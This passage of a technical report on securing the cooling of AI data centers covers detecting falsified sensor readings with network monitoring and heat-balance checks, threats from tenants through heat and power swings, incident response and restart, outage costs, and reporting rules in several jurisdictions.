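Most of these changes would need the CDU manufacturer's agreement, because altering the wiring could void the warranty or interfere with existing protection. The best time to ask is before buying. Lampe and Gold acknowledge that engineered controls are hard to scale because engineers often design them for one situation. But a company with several identical halls could reuse the design.

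Engineered controls can fail. A flow switch can stick and a relay can wear out, so both need regular tests, ideally with the controller disconnected. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, a report on its database of engineered controls, goes too far in saying they "guarantee" that unacceptable consequences are prevented or limited.

Data-center engineers also have less guidance than power engineers. Idaho National Laboratory's *CIE Knowledge Hub* lists workbooks for microgrids and substations but none for data centers. NIST's lists of security measures may not include these protections either. A gap in those lists is one theme of *Improving Cybersecurity Risk Management for Industrial Control Systems through Cyber-Informed Engineering* (Lampe, 2026), a talk hosted by NIST.

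A new site can take simplification much further. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, start with the losses an AI data center must avoid if a hostile government attacks it, then remove every feature the data center can do without. Their design has fixed software, no networking and very few people on site, and it tolerates delays and interruptions. A commercial cluster couldn't accept all of these limits. Having few people on site also makes manual override harder, so this design would depend even more on interlocks that work without anyone there.

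## Detecting false readings and unauthorized changes

Fixed limits don't stop an intruder who stays within them or who falsifies sensor readings to make a warm pipe appear cool. A site can look for such tampering with network monitoring, which tracks who logs in to the controls and which commands they send. It can also use physical monitoring, which checks whether the readings could all be true at once, given how heat and liquids behave.

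Network monitoring can miss a harmful command sent through a contractor's genuine login, or a false reading in a normal-looking message. Physical monitoring can miss a change that the plant actually carries out. If someone raises a setpoint, the coolant warms up, and all the readings are consistent with that. Physical monitoring also can't show who made a change.

### Watching commands and logins

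Intruders should be easier to spot on a cooling network than on an office network because cooling network traffic is repetitive. The same server polls the same pumps at regular intervals, and few machines need to change a setting. The most useful alerts are for a command from a machine that has never sent one, a login outside an approved visit, new software on a controller, and a disabled alarm.

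*Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* tests how well software can learn this routine. The researchers simulated a small building with one chiller, trained five programs on its normal traffic, and then ran six kinds of attack. The table shows the results for the program with the best average score.

| Attack | Attack messages caught | Share of alarms that were false |
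|---|---|---|
| Flooding the network (two kinds) | Over 99.9% | Under 2% |
| Mapping the devices | 99% | 7% |
| Changing settings | 93% | 32% |
| Sudden false sensor values | 95% | 35% |
| Replaying old sensor values | 87% | 44% |

The last three rows matter most for a cooling plant, since changing a setpoint can take a single message. On a real network, a larger share of alarms would probably be false, because normal messages far outnumber malicious ones. The researchers also tuned the programs on the sudden false values, so the results in that row look better than they should. Another of the five programs did better on changed settings, with only 15% false alarms, but it missed almost all of the flooding, so a site may need more than one program.

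The test was harder than real life in one respect, because the researchers hid network addresses from the programs. A single machine sent all the attacks, so its address would have identified them. At a real site, an unfamiliar address is a strong clue, unless the intruder is working from the BMS server.

Message timing can also reveal tampering. In *On False Data Injection Attack against Building Automation Systems*, Cash, Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) intercepted a temperature sensor's messages on real equipment that used KNX, another building protocol, and altered the values slightly. The values stayed plausible, but relaying the messages disturbed their timing. A program trained on both normal and altered traffic detected the attack every time when given five minutes of messages. This method wouldn't work against a controller that produces false values itself, because nothing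 would delay its messages.

Researchers have tried some simpler detectors in the field. *A critical review of cyber-physical security for building automation systems* (2022) lists two for BACnet. One derives rules from the devices' specifications, and the other looks for unusual changes in the mix of traffic.

Staff can catch changes that the network monitor missed by keeping an approved copy of every controller's program, setpoints and alarm limits and comparing it with the live settings each day. Any difference without a matching work order needs an explanation. A compromised controller could report its old settings, however, so staff also need to check the results against physical evidence.

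### Checking the readings against physics

Take the earlier example of eight racks. The GPUs report that they are drawing 1,040 kW, and coolant flows past them at 26.7 kg a second. By the heat balance, the coolant should warm by

1,040 ÷ (26.7 × 3.9) ≈ 10 K.

Suppose the BMS shows a rise of only 6 K. That accounts for six-tenths of the heat, or 624 kW, so 416 kW (40%) is missing. Heat can't disappear, which means that a reading is wrong, the heat is leaving by another route, or the load has only just changed. Independent measurements narrow this down:

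| Possible cause | What independent measurements would show |
|---|---|
| The return temperature reads 4 K too low | A separate thermometer on the return pipe shows the full 10 K rise; chip temperatures are normal |
| The flow reading is too low | A second meter shows about 44.5 kg/s; the chips are slightly cooler than usual |
| The GPU power reading is too high | Meters at the racks' breakers show about 624 kW; the chips are cooler than the reported load would make them |
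| Heat is going into the room | Power, flow and coolant readings are all correct; the air leaving the racks is unusually warm |
| The load has just jumped | The gap closes by itself within minutes |

The coolant will always seem to carry away less heat than the rack produces. In the 2024 tests by Heydari and colleagues, about 5% of a rack's power didn't show up in the coolant, and the gap is larger in racks with many air-cooled parts. Each site has to measure its normal gap at several loads, then look for departures from it. The check is weakest at low load. If the GPUs draw a quarter of their full power and the flow stays the same, the coolant warms by only 2.5 K, so a thermometer error of 0.4 K changes the calculated heat by 16%.

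A heat balance can come out right even when the readings are false. If the supply and return thermometers both read five degrees low, the difference between them is still correct. If the pumps slow to half flow but the building management system keeps showing the old flow and temperatures, the figures still agree. Chip temperatures would expose both problems, because the GPUs would run hotter than usual for their load. These temperatures are especially valuable because they come from the GPUs' own sensors rather than the building's.

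The check fails if every reading passes through one compromised server. An intruder there could replay readings from an earlier day with the same load, and they would satisfy the equation because they were accurate when recorded. The power and chip temperature readings should come straight from the racks over the cluster's management network, and the flow readings from a meter with its own wiring. The computer that compares them shouldn't accept logins from BMS accounts.

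Some companies sell monitoring that bypasses the controllers. SIGA's *The Case for Process-Oriented OT Cybersecurity* proposes comparing raw electrical signals from pumps and sensors with the readings on operators' screens. If a screen shows a pump at full speed while its motor draws little current, something is wrong. The idea is sound, but SIGA sells this equipment and gives no measured detection rate or delay. Data Center Post's *Closing the Cyber-Physical Gap in Data Center Security*, written by a sales executive, argues that a compromised controller or hacked operator screen can't fake or hide such signals. However, someone in the plant room could still tamper with the sensor, and an intruder who reached the monitoring computer could change its results.

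An operator can also test sensor readings by adding small random changes to a process and checking that the sensors respond. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes earlier work on this method, called "physical watermarking". In a cooling loop, the operator might vary pump speed slightly. Replayed readings wouldn't show the variations. The variations would have to be small enough not to use up thermal margin.

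### Choosing when to raise an alarm

*Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) explains the usual method. At each step, a program uses the commands, past readings and a model of the plant to predict the next readings. The difference between the prediction and the actual reading is called the residual, and an alarm sounds when the residual exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets an intruder make larger changes without being detected.

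A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, catches small errors that persist. Each minute, it adds the residual to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance for normal variation. The total can't fall below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a set level. In the table's invented example, the residual is the share of heat missing beyond the site's normal gap. The single-reading alarm sounds at 8%. The CUSUM has an allowance of 3 percentage points and an alarm level of 10.

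| Missing heat | Error in the 10 K rise | Single-reading alarm | CUSUM alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 K | Never | Never |
| 5% | 0.5 K | Never | After 5 minutes |
| 10% | 1 K | At the first reading | After 2 minutes |
| 40% | 4 K | At the first reading | At the first reading |

CUSUM detects the 5% error that the simple alarm would miss, but it takes longer than the simple alarm to detect the 10% error, so it makes sense to run both. An intruder could still hide an error of 0.2 K indefinitely, though an error that small would hardly affect the GPUs.

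*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) gives mathematical support for using a cumulative test. If an attacker takes care never to trigger an alarm, a well-tuned CUSUM allows smaller errors than a common test of single readings, provided the model of the plant is reasonably accurate.

The false-alarm rate needs to be far lower than the 1% and 10% that the same paper uses as examples. If a check runs every minute, those rates would produce about 14 or 144 false alarms a day on each cooling loop, and staff would soon ignore them. To limit false alarms to one a month across eight loops, the rate would have to be about one in 350,000 checks.

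*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo et al., 2016) compares detectors by plotting the largest deviation an attacker could cause without being noticed against the average time between false alarms. This is a better comparison than a detection percentage. A data-center buyer could ask a supplier how many degrees of warming could go undetected and how often staff would get a false alarm.

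The fault checks already built into many cooling systems can miss deliberately falsified readings. One common set of rules for air handlers checks that air enters the cooling coil warmer than it leaves. The rules allow for some sensor error, and *Sensor Attacks and Resilient Defense on HVAC Systems* (2023) describes how small falsifications can stay within that margin. Software that continually updates its baseline for normal readings may also miss slow changes, because the baseline can shift with them. Comparing current readings with records from the plant's first tests helps catch this drift, although dirt and wear will cause some of it.

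Liquid cooling responds to load changes over minutes, according to *Co-Design Optimization for Data Center Cooling System via Digital Twin* (2026), so a physical check that compares instantaneous power with instantaneous temperatures would raise false alarms whenever a job starts. Averaging the readings over several minutes avoids these false alarms but is far too slow to catch stopped pumps, so a site still needs flow switches and automatic power cuts.

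### How well the methods have done in tests

Most of the evidence comes from simulations or ordinary buildings. Feng and Nekouei (2025), in *Event-Triggered GAT-LSTM Framework for Attack Detection in Heating, Ventilation, and Air Conditioning*, trained a program to recognize different attacks from a cooling system's readings. *Smart IoT-Based Leak Forecasting and Detection for Energy-Efficient Liquid Cooling* (2025) covers a setting closer to a GPU hall, but it deals with accidental leaks. Saridou, Bendiab and colleagues (2021), in *Thermal Management in Large Data Centers*, review older work on overheating.

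| Test | Data | Detection rate and timing |
|---|---|---|
| Message timing (Cash and colleagues) | Real sensor and controller | 100%, using five minutes of messages |
| Cooling-system readings (Feng and Nekouei) | Simulated building | 98.8% accuracy |
| Leaks in liquid-cooled racks | A week of synthetic readings from four sensors | 96.5% on a score that combines missed leaks and false alarms |
| Overheating (reviewed by Saridou and colleagues) | Three months of data-center readings | 18% of anomalies predicted, 12 minutes ahead on average |

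The 18% may be the most realistic of these figures, although it looks poor beside the others. The program had to predict overheating before it happened, and real data centers are messier than simulations. A later method by the same team reached 98% accuracy in real-time detection. Neither experiment involved an attacker.

None of these tests tried to detect tampering with the liquid cooling of a working GPU cluster. An experiment in Saridou and colleagues' review may come closest. It found anomalies on real supercomputers using measurements such as power, room temperature and GPU use, but it didn't test deliberate deception.

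*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) offers a good starting point for such a test. It presents a computer model of the cooling at Frontier, a GPU-based supercomputer in Tennessee that gives off 8 to 28 MW of heat. The researchers built the model to save energy and removed sensor anomalies from their data. Testing whether a detector can tell those anomalies from deliberate changes would require data containing both.

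### Is it a fault, an intruder or a customer?

Detecting a problem doesn't establish its cause. *Graph-Native Attention Acceleration for Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) simulates 49 attacks on a building's cooling, including blocked filters and dirty coils. Ordinary neglect also causes both, and the temperature readings would look the same.

| Cause | Evidence that points to it |
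|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | One reading drifts or sticks while a separate sensor stays normal |
| Failing equipment | Separate sensors agree that flow or cooling has really fallen, and nobody has changed a setting |
| Tampering | Someone changed settings or turned off alarms without a work order, or several readings on one controller disagree with separate sensors |
| A tenant's workload | The readings are consistent, and one tenant's power use explains the change |

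None of this evidence is conclusive, because a contractor's unrecorded repair can look like an intrusion and a careful intruder can make false readings look like sensor drift. One of the cheapest tests is to send a technician to measure the pipe's temperature with a handheld thermometer. If the pipe is hotter than the BMS shows, staff know the reading is false and can start checking whether the sensor, the wiring or the software is responsible.

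Investigators can miss an attack or mistake an ordinary fault for one. Operators in Poland mistook an attack for a contractor's error, whereas Data Center Post suggests that Microsoft's 2023 cooling failure in Australia was probably an attack, arguing that five of seven chillers were very unlikely to fail together without damage. But the failures weren't independent, because one voltage dip hit all the chillers, and they may have shared the same restart logic. Wild's account of hot returning water offers another ordinary explanation. SIGA calls the event an attack outright. Neither company presents evidence of an intruder, such as an unexplained login or a changed program.

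### Heat and power swings that tenants create

A tenant can strain a shared data center without touching its controls. In the 2018 paper *Reduced Cooling Redundancy*, Gao, Xu and colleagues simulated an air-cooled room of 1,280 servers in which an attacker rented some machines and ran programs that produce a lot of heat. When the attacker used 20 servers, less than 2% of the total, cooling costs rose by roughly 5–20%. With 50, they rose by 58%, and in some scenarios local hot spots forced servers to shut down.

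Such programs are hard to tell from legitimate work because they break no rules. Software that distributes work by how busy each server is can also miss them. In one measurement, two programs kept a server equally busy, but one used almost 70 W more. Gao and colleagues recommend placing work according to heat and location instead. In their simulation, this lowered the temperature of the hottest spot by more than a degree and kept it within its limit.

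The results don't transfer directly to liquid-cooled GPUs, because much of the harm came from hot air drifting between servers. But the underlying weakness is that some landlords sell more capacity than they can cool at once, assuming tenants won't all run at full power. A GPU landlord who does the same is exposed both to a malicious tenant and to several honest ones who start large jobs on the same day.

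In *Heat Behind the Meter*, Shao, Islam and Ren describe a tenant who hides extra heat by running servers partly on batteries inside them. The servers then give off more heat than the landlord's power meters would suggest. In a simulated year at a small 8 kW site, a tenant renting 10% of the capacity caused thermal emergencies more than 3% of the time. The physical check works well here because the coolant or air carries away more heat than the metered power can account for. Shao and colleagues say such attacks are fairly easy to detect if the landlord compares power with temperature and airflow. They also suggest inspecting servers for batteries before a tenant moves in.

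Islam and Ren (2018) found in *Ohm's Law in Data Centers* that small voltage changes can reveal when neighboring tenants are using a lot of power. A malicious tenant could add its own load at those moments to overload the shared power supply. This attack is much less of a threat at a site that can carry every tenant's full contracted load at once.

*Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) considers a tenant whose GPUs switch very rapidly between high and low power. Where much of the local electricity comes through inverters, as solar power does, these swings can distort the current and might trip protective equipment. In the main simulation, 1,000 GPUs switched in perfect synchrony on a 1 MW local network that got 90% of its power through inverters. Current distortion reached 46.8%, and the network became unstable, with oscillations that grew instead of dying away.

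These are worst-case figures, since keeping 1,000 GPUs perfectly synchronized would be difficult. The paper's claim that 46.8% distortion means nearly half the current does no useful work is misleading. By the usual definition, that much distortion raises the total current by about 10% and the heating in a simple cable by about 22%, which is still bad for the equipment. A separate simulation ended in a blackout across most of a European network, but it began by disturbing 2% of the network's total load, thousands of times what 1,000 GPUs use.

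The physical experiment was much smaller, with six GPUs on an 8 kW test network. The computers' power supplies absorbed much of the fastest variation, but the UPS turned some of it into slower distortion and passed that upstream. The experiment confirmed that a tenant's program can disturb power equipment, but it didn't cause an outage.

Ji and colleagues found that ordinary monitoring gave only limited warning. The rack power meters they examined took one reading a second, which was far too slow to show the power swings. Dedicated sensors on the power lines detected the swings much better.

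Even clearly detected power swings wouldn't prove bad intent, because normal training also causes them. GPUs working on the same job all use much less power while they exchange results than while they compute. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) warns that the resulting swings could damage grid equipment if they matched certain critical frequencies. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations*, simulated how such workloads can amplify oscillations across a regional grid.

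A site with large training jobs therefore needs to smooth its power use even if the landlord trusts every tenant. Batteries or capacitors near the racks can absorb fast changes, and filters can reduce the distortion that reaches the rest of the building. The landlord can also set a contractual limit on power swings and enforce it automatically, without deciding whether a tenant is malicious or just training a model.

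## Responding, restarting and rehearsing

When a cooling alarm sounds, staff usually can't tell whether the cause is a worn pump or an intruder. The first steps are the same either way, so they don't need to know right away, but they need to avoid destroying evidence that would later identify the cause.

| Time since cooling failed | What should happen | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| First ten seconds | GPUs cut their power, a standby pump starts, and racks with no coolant flow turn off | Automatic protection |
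| First ten minutes | Staff reduce the computing load, put pumps and chillers under local control, and measure flow and temperature by hand | The shift leader and plant technicians |
| First hour | Staff close the remote connections to the controls | Security staff, with someone in the plant room to unplug cellular routers |
| Next few hours | Staff copy the controllers' logs and decide which settings they can trust | Security staff and control engineers |

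### The first ten minutes

Operators must first decide how much load to cut, which depends on whether coolant is still flowing. In the earlier example of 64 racks, a chiller failure leaves about eight minutes. Immediately halving the load roughly doubles that time, which may be enough to save a checkpoint before stopping the remaining jobs. If the pumps have stopped, waiting for a checkpoint only puts the hardware at risk.

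Meanwhile, a technician switches the coolant distribution units (CDUs) and chillers to local control. A controller that has lost its connection to the building management system (BMS) may still be following a bad setpoint, so the technician has to check the setpoint at the machine. If in doubt, a fixed high pump speed is the safe choice.

A compromised controller can display false readings. A handheld thermometer and a clamp-on flow meter, which measures flow from outside the pipe, give readings that no controller can alter. Both should be kept in the plant room, since a contractor may need an hour to bring them.

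### Closing connections and keeping the logs

Staff can cut the load while remote connections are still open, but someone has to close those connections before anyone reloads a controller. At the Polish heat plant, operators began restoring equipment while the intruders were still on the network and could have undone the work. While the connections are closed, contractors can help in person or give instructions by phone.

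Cutting the link between the BMS and the cluster software stops the software from sending leak warnings to the BMS. Staff should watch for leaks in the racks that are still running, or turn those racks off.

The Polish operators erased the controllers' logs when they reset them, and the manufacturer told CERT Polska that nobody could recover those logs. Investigators did get a record of logins from a cellular router at the wind farm. The intruders had reset the router too, but its older software kept the record.

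A site can preserve its logs by continuously copying them to a server that BMS accounts can't change. Some controllers can't send their logs anywhere. For those, the quickest solution is to install a spare and keep the suspect controller untouched for investigators. At $2 per GPU-hour, 10,000 idle GPUs cost $20,000 an hour, so a spare that shortens an outage by an hour could easily pay for itself.

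Staff can trust a setting if it matches the approved copy, physical measurements agree with it, and someone can account for every recent login and change. If any of these checks fails, reloading the controller is safer. Staff will sometimes reload a healthy controller, but that is a much smaller mistake than restarting thousands of GPUs that depend on an altered one.

### Who can stop the jobs

The shift leader needs authority to stop any job without first calling the customer or an executive. A mistaken stop is fairly cheap. If 10,000 GPUs each lose 15 minutes of work and take an hour to restart, the site loses 12,500 GPU-hours, or $25,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. An outage as long as CoreWeave's on November 20, which lasted 17 hours 39 minutes, would cost $353,000 at the same rate. Stopping the jobs is therefore worthwhile if it has more than about a 7% chance of preventing such an outage.

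Customers may object to having their jobs stopped, especially if they have a deadline. This is best settled when they sign the contract, which can list the conditions for stopping jobs and the order in which the site will stop them.

Cooling, computing and security staff need a shared plan because each group can disrupt the others' work. A cooling technician who resets a controller may erase evidence that security staff need. Security staff who disconnect a network may stop alarms from reaching the plant room. A computing team that restarts jobs too early can overload a cooling plant running on one chiller.

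A workable arrangement puts one person in charge of the incident and gives two others a veto. The head of cooling can block any increase in load, and the head of security can refuse to reconnect a controller or a contractor. Neither should be able to block an emergency shutdown.

Dragos recommends a written procedure for data-center outages. Staff should keep it on paper, along with phone numbers and the network addresses of controllers, because the usual documents and chat system may be hosted on the machines that have shut down.

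### Restarting safely

Restarting in the wrong order can cause a second outage. The following sequence keeps the GPUs off until the cooling has proved itself:

1. **Restore the controllers.** Engineers load approved programs from offline copies, set new passwords and keep remote access closed.
2. **Prove the flow.** With the GPUs off, they run the pumps and compare the controllers' readings with separate meters. They stop one pump to confirm that its standby starts.
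3. **Prove the leak protection.** They wet one sensor and check that the right breakers open and the right valves close.
4. **Bring up the racks in stages.** They might start with one rack in each row, then run a quarter of the load, half and all of it. At each stage they wait for temperatures to settle and check that the coolant carries away the expected heat.
5. **Check the hardware.** Each server runs a test of its GPUs, memory, storage and network links. Staff set aside any that fail.
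6. **Resume the job** from a saved checkpoint.

The backup used in the first step may contain the intruders' changes if it is too recent. In Poland, the intruders spent eleven days preparing, so even a backup from the previous week could in principle have included their changes. A site should keep several generations of backups, including the programs that passed its original acceptance tests. An old copy may lack legitimate updates, so engineers also need a record of what changed and why.

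Restoring programs may not be enough if staff can't reach the equipment. In Poland, the intruders locked controllers with a new password and made ten network devices unreachable. CERT Polska believes they did this to delay recovery. A recovery kit therefore needs spare network devices, the right cables, and a laptop that has never connected to the office network.

Restarting in stages also protects the plant. Hot returning water could trip the chillers again, as it did in Sydney, and thousands of servers starting together could overload the power supply. Because liquid cooling responds over minutes, the temperature may look normal throughout a two-minute stage and rise soon afterward.

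The hardware tests should check for calculation errors as well as complete failures. A failed GPU is easy to replace, but one that occasionally miscalculates can spoil a training job for days before anyone notices.

The latest checkpoint may be incomplete if the power failed while the software was saving it. If checkpoints are saved every 30 minutes, going back one more means repeating another 5,000 GPU-hours of work on a 10,000-GPU cluster. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs $10,000, a small price for avoiding a damaged file. The team can then repeat a few training steps and compare the results with those recorded before the outage.

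Once the plant is stable, operators can reconnect the BMS with read-only access. They can let it send commands again after a day or so of correct readings, and should restore contractors' remote access last.

### What the outage costs

Suppose 10,000 GPUs running one training job are off for 17 hours 39 minutes, or 17.65 hours. The idle time is

10,000 × 17.65 = 176,500 GPU-hours.

With half-hourly checkpoints, the job also loses an average of 15 minutes of work. The staged restart that follows is assumed to take six hours, and a job that needs every GPU can't resume until the last rack is back up. Newer GPUs usually cost more to rent than the $2 an hour assumed so far, so the table also shows the cost at $4.

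| Loss | GPU-hours | At $2 | At $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs off | 176,500 | $353,000 | $706,000 |
| Work since the last checkpoint | 2,500 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Six-hour staged restart | 60,000 | $120,000 | $240,000 |
| Total | 239,000 | $478,000 | $956,000 |

If the GPUs were serving separate users instead, each rack could resume work as soon as it came back. If racks returned at a steady rate, the cluster would lose about 30,000 GPU-hours during the restart, half as many as with the training job.

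Practicing the restart probably helps more than saving checkpoints more often. Cutting the restart from six hours to three would save the training job 30,000 GPU-hours, twelve times the work it loses on average by going back to the last checkpoint. More frequent checkpoints matter more for short interruptions, such as a single rack turning off.

Rental prices leave out repairs, refunds and the harm to people who depend on the service. *Data centres*, a UK government policy paper, describes how two data centers serving a hospital trust failed in a July 2022 heatwave. Most clinical IT systems at three hospitals went down, and the trust had £1.4 million in unplanned technology costs. Those systems probably used far less computing power than 10,000 GPUs, so the number of idle machines is a poor measure of the harm from an outage.

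### Rehearsals and acceptance tests

Bloomberg Government reports that companies have had few real opportunities to practice switching to another site. Its industry sources urge companies to train more and test their disaster plans under pressure. Responding to a cooling failure is even harder to practice, because a realistic test could overheat the equipment.

The best time to rehearse is before the GPUs arrive, during the acceptance test that a buyer runs before taking over a building. Electric heaters can stand in for the racks, and the contractor is still on site and has a reason to fix whatever fails.

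| Test | What counts as a pass | Where to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the BMS | Every pump and chiller keeps cooling for at least an hour, and alarms reach staff by another route | With heaters first, then on live equipment, one loop at a time and at reduced load |
| False leak alarm | One sensor turns off one rack and nothing else | On one live rack with no jobs; for a row or a hall, in simulation or with the breaker outputs disconnected |
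| Disagreeing sensors | The monitoring system raises an alarm within its promised time, and cooling doesn't fall | Live, if the false value goes only to a copy of the data; otherwise on a test bench |
| Loss of a pump group | The load drops and a standby pump starts before any heater or chip reaches its limit | With heaters before opening; afterward on a test bench, never on loaded GPUs |
| Restoring a controller | A spare runs the approved program within the planned time | On a test bench |

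The test for losing the BMS should cut its network connection without first signaling the controllers. If the contractor shuts the BMS down normally, it may first send every machine a safe setpoint, which an attacker wouldn't do. The test should also start from a poor setpoint within the permitted limits, to show whether the local controllers return to their own safe values.

A simulation can show that the logic is right, but it can't reveal a stuck valve or a wire on the wrong terminal. For the largest shutdowns, a site can combine two partial tests. Engineers feed simulated alarms to the real controller with its outputs disconnected and check which breakers it signals to open. Then, during planned maintenance, they open those breakers one at a time.

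**A few successful tests are weak evidence that a protection is reliable.** A protection that fails 26% of the time would still pass ten tests in a row about 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence takes 59 consecutive passes. A site that tests each of eight identical rows twice a year would need nearly four years to collect that many results. Identical rows also share any design mistake, which repeating the tests would not reveal.

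People also need to rehearse, and the invented BRG attack would make a good script for a discussion exercise. Some exercises are best held at night and without the most experienced engineer. The organizers shouldn't reveal whether the cause is a fault or an attack, since the staff won't know that in a real failure.

A reviewer deciding whether a site is protected should ask to see:

- dated test results with the raw readings, including failed tests and what the site did about them;
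- every change to controller programs, limits and interlocks since the last test;
- a log of interlocks that someone has bypassed, with the reason and the date of restoration;
- the age of the oldest and newest controller backups, and how long the last restoration took;
- the names of people who can stop jobs or cut off a contractor on each shift;
- the timeline and root-cause report from the last real cooling failure.

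A test history with no failures suggests that the tests are too easy. Pumps, sensors and people fail often enough that a demanding program should find some problems.

### Reporting duties in four places

An operator may have to report an attack before it understands what happened. The table lists the main duties in force in early December 2026.

| Place | Duty | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| UK | None specifically for data centers, but larger cloud providers must report serious incidents | 72 hours |
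| EU | Data-center providers must report significant incidents | 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notice |
| US | Public companies must disclose material cyber incidents | Four business days after judging the incident material |
| Australia | Operators of critical data-storage or processing sites must report cyberattacks | 12 hours if the attack significantly affects availability, and 72 hours for lesser effects |

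**The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is not yet law.** The House of Commons considered Lords amendments on November 24, and the Lords were due to take the Bill up again on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Operators would have to send a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, then tell customers who were likely to have been harmed. Business Quarter says the full reports would go to the Information Commissioner, but the government's policy paper names Ofcom, the communications regulator, for data centers.

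The Bill would cover data centers with at least 1 megawatt of IT load, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Eight racks of 130 kW exceed the lower limit. Ten thousand GPUs in such racks would use about 18 megawatts and exceed both. Operators would also have to report near misses that could have had a significant impact, which might include a case where staff removed an intruder before any rack overheated.

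Even after the Bill passes, these duties will start only when ministers make further regulations, which will also define a "significant" impact. *Data centres*, a parliamentary briefing by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), notes that the government made data centers part of the country's critical national infrastructure in September 2024. But the policy paper, last updated in March 2026, acknowledges that the sector still has no minimum requirements for cybersecurity or resilience. The 72-hour duty in the table comes from older rules for cloud services, which may cover a company that rents out GPUs. Data-protection law can also apply if an attack affects personal data.

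The EU has stricter rules. Its NIS2 directive, which member states apply through their own laws, sets the reporting deadlines, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) defines which incidents count. Under *Article 8*, as reproduced by Advisera, an incident is significant if a data-center service is completely unavailable, or if its availability is limited for more than an hour. Neither condition requires a suspected attack, so a long cooling failure may have to be reported before its cause is known.

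A direct loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, also makes an incident reportable, according to A&O Shearman's *EU digital providers under NIS2 get final implementing regulation on cybersecurity*. At $2 per GPU-hour, the outage in the worked example might fall just short of €500,000, but it would still be reportable because it lasted more than an hour. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, several short failures can count together if they have the same root cause, happen within six months and jointly exceed the financial limit. This is another reason for operators to investigate brief pump trips.

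Most private data centers in the United States still have no duty to report an attack to CISA. A final rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Once the rule takes effect, covered organizations will have 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Until then, they can report voluntarily, and CISA can protect their submissions from public disclosure.

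The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also gives public companies four days to disclose an incident after they decide that it is material, meaning important to investors, as *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update* explains. In *Joint Petition for Rulemaking*, posted on the SEC's website, petitioners ask the agency to drop this duty, so companies should check that it still applies. State breach laws mostly concern personal data and may not cover an attack that only stops the pumps.

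Australia has the shortest reporting deadline, but it applies only to cyber incidents, not to ordinary cooling faults. Its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers data storage and processing, mainly where a provider serves governments or other critical industries. A site that only trains its owner's models may fall outside the Act. A separate law gives many businesses 72 hours to report a ransom payment.

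Most of these reporting deadlines run from when the operator becomes aware of the incident, so the shift log should record who first suspected an attack and when. CERT Polska recommends reporting unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. Most of these laws don't require that, but the Polish attack came to light partly because the plant reported a failure it couldn't explain.
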